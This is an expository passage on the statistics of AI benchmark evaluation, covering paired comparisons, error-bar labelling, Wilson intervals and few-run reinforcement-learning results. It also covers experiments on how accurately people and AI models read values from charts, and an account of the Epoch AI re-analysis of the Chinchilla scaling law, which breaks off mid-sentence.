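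With pairing and repeated runs, an evaluator can detect much smaller differences between models on a small benchmark. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 items. Wang estimates that two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points for significance if the evaluator ignores the pairing and runs each model once. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs of each model reduces it to between 2 and 4.

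Miller also gives a formula for planning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

n = 7.85 × (V_difference + V_answers,C/K + V_answers,D/K)/δ²

items, where V_difference is the variance, across items, of the difference between the models' average scores. For a difference of 3 points and no variation in answers, Miller arrives at 969 items. That example contains a slip, however. Two scores with a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5 have a V_difference of 1/12, while Miller uses 1/9. The corrected answer is about 727. With one answer per item and Miller's other assumptions, a benchmark of 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points. Ten answers per item bring this down to about 7.

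### Bars without labels

Suppose a chart shows model C's score with an unlabeled error bar that extends 2.05 points in each direction. If the bar is one standard error, the 95% confidence interval extends 4.0 points each way. If the bar is already a 95% interval, the standard error is only 1.05 points. The first standard error is almost twice the second, and reducing it to the second would take almost four times as many items.

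A reader can work out whether a bar shows one standard error or a 95% interval if the evaluator reports the score, the number of items and the number of runs. For a score of 70% on 500 items from a single run, the formula gives a standard error of 2.05 points, so the bar must be one standard error. A 95% interval of the same length would require about 1,920 items. If the 70% were an average over many runs, the standard error could be as low as 1.2 points under Miller's example split, and a 95% interval would be about 2.3 points each way. That is so close to 2.05 that a reader who didn't know the number of runs couldn't tell which one the bar showed.

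The possible readings of an error bar differ even more when there are few runs. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the small model trained by one agent averaged 58.7% in mathematics over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The standard error is 5.6/√3, or 3.2 points. A 95% interval extends 14 points each way, because three values give a poor estimate of the spread and the multiplier is therefore 4.3 instead of 1.96. An evaluator could draw any of these three as the error bar. *ParetoRSI-Gym* labels its figures as standard deviations, so a reader can calculate the other two.

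Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found several published charts that don't make clear what their error bars or ranges represent. Scale AI, which runs leaderboards, printed scores with a plus-or-minus figure that it described only as a range. Epoch AI's interactive charts labelled the bars as standard errors in only two of their views. Anthropic described some of its bars as "bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they were standard errors or intervals. Bootstrapping means repeatedly resampling the existing data to see how much the result varies. The phrase "within problems" suggests that the bars cover variation in answers but not the choice of problems. The only report Arawjo found with clearly labelled 95% intervals came from METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete.

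Arawjo argues that developers should draw 95% confidence intervals by default and always label them. An interval of one standard error each way contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but experiments on reading charts have found that many readers treat the ends of a bar as firm limits. Drawing standard errors therefore makes differences look more certain than they are. For example, the one-standard-error bars for models C and D almost exactly touch, at 72.0%. A reader could easily conclude that D is ahead, though the unpaired z is only 1.41.

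Confidence intervals can mislead in the other direction, by obscuring a significant difference. The 95% intervals of models C and D overlap widely, from 70.2% to 74.0%, but the paired difference may still be significant. Even without pairing, two 95% intervals of equal length that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither kind of bar can replace an interval around the difference itself. But a reader who is too cautious about a small lead usually does less harm than one who is too confident, so Arawjo's default is sensible for charts. In tables, Miller's format of a standard error in brackets under each score works just as well, provided the heading labels the bracketed numbers.

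### Small benchmarks

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution. Thirty items may be too few for this approximation. Suppose a model gets 29 of 30 right, or 96.7%. The formula gives a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval from 90.2% to 103.1%, which includes impossible scores. If the model gets all 30 right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, even though the model could still fail on other items.

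The Wilson interval avoids both problems. Instead of calculating one standard error from the observed score, it considers each possible true accuracy and asks whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that this true accuracy would produce. With p for the observed score and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

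For 29 correct out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 83.3% to 99.4%. The lower end is 83.3% because, if that were the true accuracy, the standard error on 30 items would be 6.8 points, and the observed 96.7% would be 1.96 standard errors above it. For 30 out of 30, the interval runs from 88.6% to 100%. A reader can calculate these intervals whenever a paper reports the number of correct answers and the number of items, and so does not have to accept an unsuitable error bar on a small test.

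Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often different types of interval contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which made 80,000 tests in total. With 100 items, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so it missed one and a half times as often as it should. It did worse with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which many evaluators use as a safer choice, were also too narrow.

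Two methods, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, came close to the stated 95% at every size. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely and updates it with the results. For 29 out of 30, it gives 83.3% to 99.2%, nearly the same as Wilson's. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an older "exact" method, was wider than necessary.

The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, including ones in which models usually do very well or very badly, the Bayesian intervals lost some accuracy but generally remained at least as reliable as the normal ones.

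Fewer methods work well for more complicated designs. On small clustered tests, intervals with Miller's correction also fell short of their stated coverage, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters reached it. In small paired comparisons, all the non-Bayesian intervals in the simulation fell well short. This problem doesn't affect the paired z of 1.99 for models C and D, which is based on 500 items, but it would affect the same calculation on 30 items.

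Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval is fine for thousands of items, and they deliberately give no exact minimum. Their disagreement with Miller, who recommends the central limit theorem, is mostly about small tests and extreme scores. For model A's 150 out of 198, the normal interval is 69.8% to 81.7% and the Wilson interval is 69.3% to 81.2%. The endpoints differ by half a point, which is too little to change the choice of model. But many tests that matter for safety or for a specialised use have a few dozen items, and strong models get nearly all of them right, so the choice of interval matters more there.

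### Few training runs

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, faced these problems before most evaluation focused on language models. Each run in their experiments trains a system from start to finish, and five runs on each of more than 50 Atari video games could take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Researchers usually did 3 to 10 runs and published the mean or median without a range.

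To test how far such results could be trusted, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five published algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs, treating each set as if it came from a separate paper. The median scores varied so much that some published rankings may have been wrong. The algorithm DER, for example, was probably better than OTR, although the published scores suggested the reverse. Reliable medians on this benchmark needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers had commonly assumed were enough.

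Using few runs also shifted the median systematically. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median with 5 runs was 0.03 higher than with 100 runs, on a scale where 1 is human performance. SPR's average improvement over a rival was only 0.08. Researchers also reported different kinds of scores, a problem that more runs could not have fixed. CURL's developers used the best score reached during training, while others used the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues used the best score during training for DER too, DER scored far higher than CURL.

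Few groups can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed ways to learn more from a few. They suggested bootstrapping across all the games together, which gave good intervals with 10 runs but intervals that were too narrow with 3. They also proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive than the mean to one game with a very high score, and it varies less than the median. Because a table of 26 means and standard deviations is hard to read, they recommended plotting the share of runs that exceed each score. They asked researchers to publish every run, and released all of their own.

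Later work gave less reason to rely on statistics from only 10 runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of 95% interval from 10 runs on a simple navigation task, and four of the intervals did not contain the average of 250 runs. In this example, the bootstrap needed about 20 runs to give accurate intervals.

The same pattern appeared when developers began using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested such models on mathematics competitions, including AIME'24, which has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. The paper gives the standard deviation between runs on small tests as 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is implausible. If answers to 30 problems vary independently, the standard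 deviation of the score can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The paper's own table gives 3.3 to 7.7 points on AIME'24 for ten small models based on DeepSeek-R1. The 15 points may be the difference between the best and worst runs.

A reader can use the table to test the claimed improvements. The original model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Open-RS2, one of the retrained versions, averaged 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.7. The standard error of the difference is √((4.8² + 7.7²)/10), or 2.9 points, so the lead of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6, and its lead of 8.3 points is 3.2 standard errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found, across six benchmarks, that DeepScaleR was the only one of the nine retrained versions with robust, significant gains. The standard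 errors calculated here cover only variation in answers to the same 30 problems, but DeepScaleR also led by 8 points on the next year's competition.

### What counts as success

An error bar is useful only if the reader knows what the score measures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The same answers produce very different scores under different scoring rules. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in repeated attempts was enough for a family. They averaged 86%, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants.

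All of these measures are legitimate. A user who can check answers and try again may care about the 100%, while someone who wants to automate a task without supervision should look at the 86%. A chart labelled only "accuracy" could show any of them, and a narrow error bar would not help the reader find out which.

A reader also cannot convert one score into another without knowing how the failures are distributed. Suppose a model gets 97% of single attempts right and has four attempts at each item. If its failures are spread at random, it gets all four right on 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the items. If it always fails the same 3% of the items, the figure is 97%. The scoring rule also changes the precision. The strict rule counts families, and there are only 136 of them, so a score of 86% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

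## Experiments on reading numbers from figures and tables

Most people who see a chart judge by eye which model is ahead and by how much. Readers who need numbers can click on the marks with digitising software or give the image to an AI model. Researchers have tested all three methods, and only careful digitising comes close to the precision that pixels and file formats allow.

### Judging a chart by eye

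Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, proposed that people read charts through a small set of basic visual judgments, and ranked these by expected accuracy. Position along a common scale ranked first, followed by position along separate but identical scales; length, direction and angle, which tied for third; area; volume and curvature; and shading and colour saturation.

They then tested part of the ranking. In one experiment, 51 people looked at 50 bar charts, each with two marked bars or segments, and quickly judged what percentage the smaller one was of the larger. In some charts the marked parts stood on the same baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. In others the marked parts were segments of stacked bars that started at different heights, so people had to compare lengths. A second experiment, also with 51 people, compared bar charts with pie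 charts of the same numbers.

Cleveland and McGill averaged the errors on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the typical error was about 2.5 to 3.5 for positions and 5 to 6.5 for lengths. In the second experiment it was 1.9 for bar charts and 3.9 for pie charts. (The paper describes the length errors as 40% to 250% larger than the position errors, but the underlying ratios are 1.4 and 2.5, so the upper figure should be 150%.)

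People misidentified the smaller part in only 4 of 2,550 judgments. But the smaller value was never more than 83% of the larger one, and leading models' scores are often closer than that. Model B's 145 correct answers on GPQA-Diamond are 97% of model A's 150. A reading error of 2.5 points would hide most of this gap or nearly double it.

Adding a frame to a bar chart can make small differences easier to see. By Weber's law, a standard result in the psychology of perception, how easily people notice a difference between two lengths depends on its size relative to those lengths. Model A's bar is 3% longer than model B's, which is hard to see. If the chart has a frame that ends at 100%, the empty space above B's bar is 10% longer than the space above A's, which is easier to notice. Cleveland and McGill use Weber's law to explain the benefit of framed bars.

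Their follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, again found position judgments the most accurate and area judgments the least. Accuracy also depended on the distance between the two objects being compared, so it matters which bars a chart places side by side. Davis, Pu and colleagues replicated and extended the original experiment. They argue that the ranking describes an average observer and can differ between individuals.

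### Graphs against tables

Cleveland and McGill accepted that tables would be better than graphs if the only purpose were to convey exact numbers. Schonlau and Peters (2008), in *Graph Comprehension*, tested this with 897 members of a nationally representative US web panel, who answered questions about data shown as a bar chart, a pie chart or a table. Participants answered most accurately when they used tables. Adding a decorative third dimension slightly reduced accuracy for pie charts but did not affect it for bar charts.

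Whether a table or a graph works better depends on the question the reader is trying to answer. *Flexibility in data interpretation* (2013) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that tables are as good as graphs, or better, for looking up single values. For relationships among several values, most studies found graphs better, though one found the opposite. In a 1991 experiment, people looked up values faster and more accurately in tables but did better with graphs when they had to compare differences between pairs of points.

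The paper's first experiment gave 127 students invented results from a drink-tasting study with two flavours and two age groups. The students judged whether flavour affected the ratings, whether age did, and whether the effect of flavour depended on age. They saw each dataset as a line graph, a table and a passage of text. The graphs had the exact values printed next to the points, so all three forms contained the same information. Accuracy averaged 69% and did not differ significantly between the forms, but the students needed 5.5 seconds per graph and 6.3 per table.

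The students' accuracy also differed more between the two variables with graphs than with tables. With graphs, they were right 77% of the time about flavour, which appeared as two coloured lines, and 61% of the time about age, which ran along the horizontal axis. With tables, they were right 75% of the time about flavour and 63% about age. The students had been trained on the flavour question but not on the age question. This explains some of the gap in both formats, but not why it was wider for graphs. Across two experiments, people detected effects of the variable in the legend more easily than effects of the variable on the axis. A chart with models in the legend and test conditions on the axis therefore probably makes differences between models easier to notice than differences between conditions. However, these datasets had only four numbers each, and a model report may compare ten models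 on twenty benchmarks.

### Misread error bars

Published researchers also misjudge error bars. Belia and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, invited researchers who had published articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two means with error bars. The 473 respondents adjusted the figure until they thought the difference was just statistically significant at the 5% level. Many did not properly distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals, and did not appreciate that the right adjustment depends on whether the two means come from independent groups or from repeated measurements of the same group.

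The correct answers follow from the formulas for comparing two models. If both scores have the same standard error and the samples are large, the difference is just significant when the bars look like this:

| What the bars show | Independent scores | Paired scores, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error each way | A gap of about 0.8 standard errors between the bars | The bars just touch |
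| 95% confidence interval | The bars overlap by 29% of their length | The bars overlap by half their length |

Readers can find out which row applies from a label under the chart. The columns matter just as much for AI evaluations, but the chart doesn't show the correlation, so even a reader who knows all four rules cannot decide a close case by looking at the chart.

Error bars can also show the spread of individual outcomes rather than uncertainty about the mean. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) distinguishes the two kinds of bar, which can look very different for the same data. Belia and colleagues studied other fields, but their respondents had published research, and there is no obvious reason to expect readers of model reports to interpret error bars better.

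### Digitising by hand

Digitising software lets people measure the values in a graph instead of estimating them by eye. In WebPlotDigitizer, a widely used program, a person clicks on two known points on each axis and then on each mark. In *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted…*, Turner, Korevaar and colleagues (2023) tested the program on 43 published graphs for which they also had the original data. Each graph showed a measurement over time, before and after a change such as a new law. Four people digitised all the graphs after about an hour of training.

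The participants read the vertical values accurately, with each person's median error in the vertical scale below half a percent. They made more mistakes with dates. Depending on the person, the time points were off by at least half a period in 4 to 15 of the 43 graphs, often because the points did not line up with the tick marks. Participants also missed some points, mostly in graphs that had a line without separate markers.

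Few of these mistakes affected the conclusions. Turner and colleagues calculated the effect of each change from both the digitised data and the original data. For three of the four people who digitised the graphs, the two sets of results always agreed on statistical significance. For the fourth, they disagreed on one of the 43 immediate effects and two of the 43 changes in trend. One of the four also recorded the time taken, which averaged 3 minutes and 41 seconds per graph.

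The sample left out the least readable graphs, though. Turner and colleagues excluded 17 of their initial 60 datasets, including five because they could not tell the points in the graph apart, two because the graph showed only summaries, and three because the graph and the data did not match.

Other tests on known values also found small errors. *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function* checked WebPlotDigitizer readings against 80 values that the researchers had measured, and found an error of 0.85%. An error of that size would change model A's score by 0.6 percentage points, or just over one correct answer out of 198.

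Error bars are harder to digitise than the main bars. Turner and colleagues cite a study in which six people digitised 26 bar charts and two scatter plots. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the original data, the main values scored above 0.99 and the standard errors only above 0.92. An error of one pixel is a larger share of a shorter line. On an axis with 400 pixels for 100 points, a standard error of 2.05 points is 8 pixels long, so one pixel changes it by 12%. A reader who needs the standard error can often calculate it more accurately from the score and the number of items.

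Researchers trust hand digitising enough to use it as the reference for automatic methods. In *A computer vision-based approach for automatically extracting data from bar chart raster images*, two reviewers digitised 28 bar charts from medical trials, and the averages of their readings were used as the true values. This test can show that a program agrees with people, but not that it is more accurate than they are.

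### Digitising with AI models

Polak and Morgan (2025), in *Leveraging Vision Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs for Automated Data Extraction from Plots*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract the data from a plot, write code to redraw it and compare the two images. On published plots that the system accepted as readable, the vertical error averaged 2.6% of the data's range. They attribute much of the error to the model's tendency to continue patterns. For example, given points with horizontal values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.1, 5 and 6, the model would often report the 4.1 as 4.

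*PlotGround* tests newer models and takes the correct answers from data that researchers deposited with their papers, so it doesn't rely on a person's reading. It has 1,119 questions about figures in 1,066 biology preprints. Each question asks for the value of one mark, such as the height of a named bar, and the model sees the whole figure. Sixteen models took the test in 2026, including these six:

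| Model | Within 2% | Within 5% | Cost per question, in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | 87.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% | 83.8% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.7% | 81.2% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.2% | 77.1% | 2.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.2% | 62.5% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp | 17.0% | 28.6% | 0.3 |

Even the 2% tolerance is wide for a benchmark chart. If the true value is 150 correct answers, it accepts any reading from 147 to 153. The 5% tolerance accepts 143 to 157, so the model reading the chart could give model A's bar model B's score and still be marked correct.

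The researchers found two common problems in examples of wrong answers. On logarithmic axes, the models had trouble estimating values between labelled ticks. In one case a model answered 300 when the true value was about 253, an error of 19% that looks small on the page. Models also tended to report the nearest labelled tick. One bar with a value of 4.99 clearly extended past the last gridline on an axis labelled from 0 to 4, yet eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4. People round too, and Cleveland and McGill's subjects often answered in multiples of five.

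People with digitising software still seem to be more accurate than the best of these models. Reviewers checked every PlotGround question with WebPlotDigitizer before the test. Of 1,205 candidate questions, 1,074 passed the first check, which required a reading within 2% of the expected answer. That is 89% of the candidates and 96% of the questions in the final benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. The comparison favours the reviewers because their checks decided which questions stayed in, but some questions failed the first check because their expected answers were wrong, not because the reviewers misread the figures.

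PlotGround's figures are also easier to read than many others. All of them come from biology papers with deposited data, and the selection favoured large marks with few others nearby. Accuracy could be lower on a crowded chart where models' results overlap. Among the five most common chart types, every model did worst on either scatter plots or volcano plots (a kind of scatter plot common in genetics), where it has to find one labelled point among many.

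In *PlotPick*, Carstensen (2026) compared general-purpose AI models with DePlot, a small model trained specifically to turn charts into tables. The score combines the share of extracted numbers that are right with the share of true numbers found, at a 5% tolerance. On 300 computer-generated charts, DePlot scored 74.3% and the nine general models scored between 79.1% and 96.0%. Much of the gap came from box plots, where each box shows several values but DePlot returned only one. DePlot scored 87.0% on 529 charts from PlotQA, a benchmark whose training charts it had learned from. Of the six general models tested on PlotQA, two scored about 89% and the other four scored lower than DePlot, with the lowest at 56.7%.

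This score ignores which bar or line a number belongs to, so a system that swapped the values of models A and B would score the same. Carstensen also shows how much a 5% error can distort a comparison. If two groups have means of 20 and 22 and a standard deviation of 5, the difference is 0.40 standard deviations. Misreading the means by up to 5% in opposite directions can change this to anything from −0.02 to 0.82.

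The first version of *PlotPick* claimed that every general model beat DePlot on both benchmarks. Carstensen withdrew the claim because, for 427 of the 529 PlotQA charts, the scoring program had compared the models' answers with the category labels (years) instead of the plotted values. The correction was possible because Carstensen had kept the models' replies. Google had scheduled one of the models for shutdown in May 2026, so no one could have repeated that run.

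Readings from vector figures are much more precise. Sun and Xiao compared recovered values with deposited data for published figures from several plotting programs and found a median error of about 0.09%. On a score of 75.8%, this is 0.07 points, small enough to identify the exact number of correct answers in a single run, though half the errors were larger. For the typical figure, the file type affected precision more than the reader's skill did. In the best case, the points in a figure from the Planck space telescope matched the project's released data to about one part in a billion.

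### The same questions with source tables

PlotGround also directly compared figures and tables. It reworded 500 questions to remove mentions of figures, then gave them to Claude Code, a program that lets a model work in steps with files and tools, running on Claude Sonnet 5. The model always had the paper's text, along with the figures, the deposited tables, or both.

| Available evidence | Correct within 5% | Cost per question | Time per question |
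|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | $0.41 | 139 seconds |
| Tables | 97.4% | $0.11 | 51 seconds |
| Both | 98.2% | $0.12 | 51 seconds |

With tables, the agent made about a quarter as many mistakes and cost 72% less to run. The 7.4-point lead is almost five standard errors even without pairing, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference between "tables" and "both" is four questions, which could easily be chance.

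The agent took about 26 steps per question, repeatedly enlarged the relevant part of the figure, and in most runs measured pixel positions. The same model scored 74.4% in the main test, where it had only one look at each figure. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since the wording and image resolution also differed, but they suggest that many errors come from reading figures too hastily.

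Figures and tables differed far more in precision than in accuracy. Among the answers within 5%, the median error was 0.39% with figures and 0.001% with tables. For a count of 150 correct answers, an error of 0.39% is about 0.6 of an answer, so rounding to the nearest whole number would give the wrong count. An error of 0.001% is small enough that rounding would give the correct count.

When it had both tables and figures, the agent opened a table for 492 of the 500 questions and looked at a figure for only 20. But all the questions asked for single values, a task for which tables also worked better in experiments with people.

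### The case for figures

Many statisticians think researchers use too many tables. Gelman, Pasarica and Dodhia (2002), in *Let's practice what we preach*, examined the tables in an issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and showed how graphs could present the results better in less space. Kastellec and Leoni (2007), in *Using Graphs Instead of Tables in Political Science*, found that political scientists published tables much more often than graphs. They redrew several published tables as graphs, including some of regression results, and argue that graphs make it easier to understand the data and draw correct inferences.

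Redrawn examples show that a good graph is possible for many tables, but they do not measure what readers learn from it. Experiments with readers support the argument for graphs when the task is to see patterns and relationships, and contradict it when the task is to look up values. Cleveland and McGill suggest that graphs help with patterns because people looking at a scatter plot see the slope between two points directly and can imagine a smooth curve through all of them. When Cleveland and McGill drew the same pairs of values as pairs of bars, the curve was hard to see, although every value was still there. Similarly, a reader can see from a line that a model's score stops improving after a certain number of attempts, but would have to work this out from a column of percentages.

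Plots can also show a distribution that a summary leaves out. Suppose two models each have eight runs, and a table gives both an average of 75.0% and a standard deviation of 5.3 points. The first model may have scored 70% four times and 80% four times. The second may have scored 76.9% seven times and 61.8% once. In the first case, something seems to split the runs into two groups, perhaps a difference between providers. In the second, one run probably failed. A plot with one dot per run makes the difference obvious, so the evaluator can tell which problem to investigate.

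A bar chart with error bars would look the same for both models, so this supports plotting individual values, not using figures in general. A table of all eight scores would also show the difference, but tables don't work for larger datasets because readers can't see the shape of a distribution in a list of several hundred item scores.

### Publishing the numbers with the figure

Readers need the numbers to look up a value, find a small difference or make a new calculation, and a plot to see a trend, an outlier or the shape of a distribution. An evaluator can provide both by publishing the numbers behind each plot in a table or file.

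Adding numbers does not seem to make a figure less useful. In *Flexibility in data interpretation*, people read graphs with printed values faster than tables. PlotGround's agent did at least as well with both figures and tables as with tables alone. Printed labels would be unreadable on a plot with hundreds of points, but a separate file can hold all the values.

Many researchers do not publish the numbers. Turner and colleagues began with 230 data series, found the data for only 10 in the publications, and got another 50 from the authors. PlotGround found that 28% of 37,635 biology preprints with supplementary files included a spreadsheet or similar table. These results reflect habits in other fields and don't show that publishing the numbers is difficult.

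A file can still be hard to use. The PlotGround pipeline examined 22,541 parts of figures that it had tentatively linked to deposited tables, and it could reliably reconstruct the plotted values for 3,894 (17%). It rejected some parts for reasons unrelated to the tables, such as values already printed in the figure, but in other cases it was unclear which column the figure showed or how the authors had rescaled the data. Even with the right tables, the agent got 13 of 500 questions wrong. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by releasing the exact values plotted, labelled as in the figure, and the item-level results behind them.

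A figure may also differ from its deposited data. While checking candidate questions, PlotGround's reviewers found eight figures whose values did not match the data, and no mistake in the reconstruction explained the differences. In one, a bar ended at about 7.7 where the data gave 8.28. In another, the survival curves of two groups of animals appeared to have the wrong labels, because the figure showed one group dying out first and the individual records showed the other. Eight of 1,205 candidates is less than 1%, but the pipeline had already removed any value that differed from the figure by 15% or more, so the true rate may be higher. Turner and colleagues found mismatches in 3 of their 60 cases.

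These disagreements are a reason to publish both the figure and the file. A reader needs both to discover that there is a problem, and can then at least ask the authors which one is correct.

### What better chart-reading software can change

AI models could make this kind of check routine, but they are not yet accurate enough to do it alone. Comparing figures with data using GPT-5.6 Sol and a 5% threshold would flag about 140 of PlotGround's 1,119 sound questions because of misreadings, alongside at most 8 real disagreements. A person would have to review all of them.

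Better software will probably also eliminate rounding to the nearest tick and most mistakes on logarithmic axes, since people who use a digitiser already avoid them. It can make digitising easy enough that readers extract the data from every chart in a report. For raster images, accuracy will then stop improving at about one pixel, which is usually too coarse for a score averaged over eight runs.

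Reading charts more accurately can't recover information that the evaluator left out, such as what an unlabelled error bar means or which items two models both got right. It also can't correct a figure that is wrong. For all eight figures that disagreed with their data, GPT-5.6 Sol's reading matched the figure.

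## The Chinchilla scaling law, re-analysed from a figure

In 2024, four researchers at Epoch AI recovered 245 training runs from a figure in the influential Chinchilla paper, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", because its tables did not list them. They found that one of the paper's equations fitted these runs badly. The paper also printed one number rounded so heavily that the rounding distorted the equation's predictions more than errors in reading the figure did.

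### The claim and the formula

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. Model size is measured in parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. They concluded that developers who double the size of a model should also double its training text. Under a scaling law from 2020, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

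To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took as much computing as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb.

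Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways. Two of the methods find the best model size at various levels of computing directly from the training runs, and then extend the trend. The other method fits a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable. The terms A/N^α and B/D^β are the additional losses from limited model size and limited training data, respectively. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a given C, the model size that minimises L is proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). When a is 0.5, model size and the number of training tokens should grow in the same proportion as C increases.

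The printed results already showed signs of a problem. The two direct methods gave values for a of 0.50 and 0.49, while the formula gave 0.46. The 80% interval for the formula's value ran from 0.454 to 0.455, which does not include 0.46, and was 72 times narrower than the interval for one of the direct methods. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the lower value to a slight curvature in the trend and to the fit favouring runs with more computing. A reader could doubt this explanation but could not test it without data from the runs.

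### Recovering the runs

One figure in the original Chinchilla paper shows training runs as dots. The horizontal axis gives the computing used, the vertical axis gives the model size, and the dot's colour gives the loss. For *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) saved the original PDF as an SVG file, which a program can search as text, and extracted each dot's position and fill colour.

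They used the axis labels to convert each point's position into compute and model size. Neither axis shows the number of tokens, so they calculated it by dividing compute by 6N, where N is the model size. To convert colours into losses, they went down the figure's colour scale one pixel at a time and worked out each colour's loss from its height on the scale.

The logarithmic colour scale has only 256 colours for losses from 2 to 5. Each colour therefore covers about 0.36% of the loss, or 0.007 at a loss of 2 and 0.018 at a loss of 5. Besiroglu and colleagues put the precision at roughly 0.01. The vertical axis has labels but no tick marks, so they assumed that the middle of each label was level with the value it named.

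This gave Besiroglu and colleagues 245 of the more than 400 runs. Five of these had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar compute. All five models were very large for the amount of text they were trained on, with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of the main fit. Including them barely changed a, but nearly tripled the standard error of β.

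### The new fit

Besiroglu and colleagues call their paper a replication attempt, but it is a re-analysis in the sense used here, since they trained no new models. They fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 runs and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The value of *a* rose to 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, and the formula now agreed with the two direct methods. Of the five fitted parameters, only *E* and *β* differed significantly from the published values. The estimate of *B* was five times the original, but its standard error was 1,293, so the difference alone means little.

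An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors in each direction, so the new interval for a was 0.046 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues round this to 0.05, about 50 times the published width of 0.001. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower would need 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, or 240 × 2,500 = 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500.

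The printed calculation, "240 × 2116 = 600,000", is wrong, as the product is about 508,000. The figure 2,116 is 46², so it probably comes from the unrounded width of 0.046. Rounding in the original interval affects the estimate more. Its ends are given to three decimals, so its true width could be almost 0.002, and about 127,000 runs would then be enough. Even that is hundreds of times more than Hoffmann and colleagues had, so the published interval was too narrow.

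### An optimiser that stopped early

Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, explained the narrow interval after the first version of the re-analysis appeared. An optimiser adjusts the parameters of a fit step by step to reduce the total error, and stops when further steps bring too little improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. With more than 400 runs, this made every improvement more than 400 times smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached the best values.

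The same mistake affected the confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it by bootstrapping, refitting the formula to many random selections of the runs. Each refit stopped close to its starting values, so the results hardly differed between selections. This made the interval narrow, but it contained almost no information about the uncertainty in a.

### What rounding did

Besiroglu and colleagues found the second problem in the paper's source files. The paper gives β as 0.28, but comments in the files that produced its text contain the more precise value of 0.2849. The difference is less than 2%, but β is an exponent applied to a very large number. For a model trained on 10^11 tokens, rounding changes the data term B/D^β by a factor of

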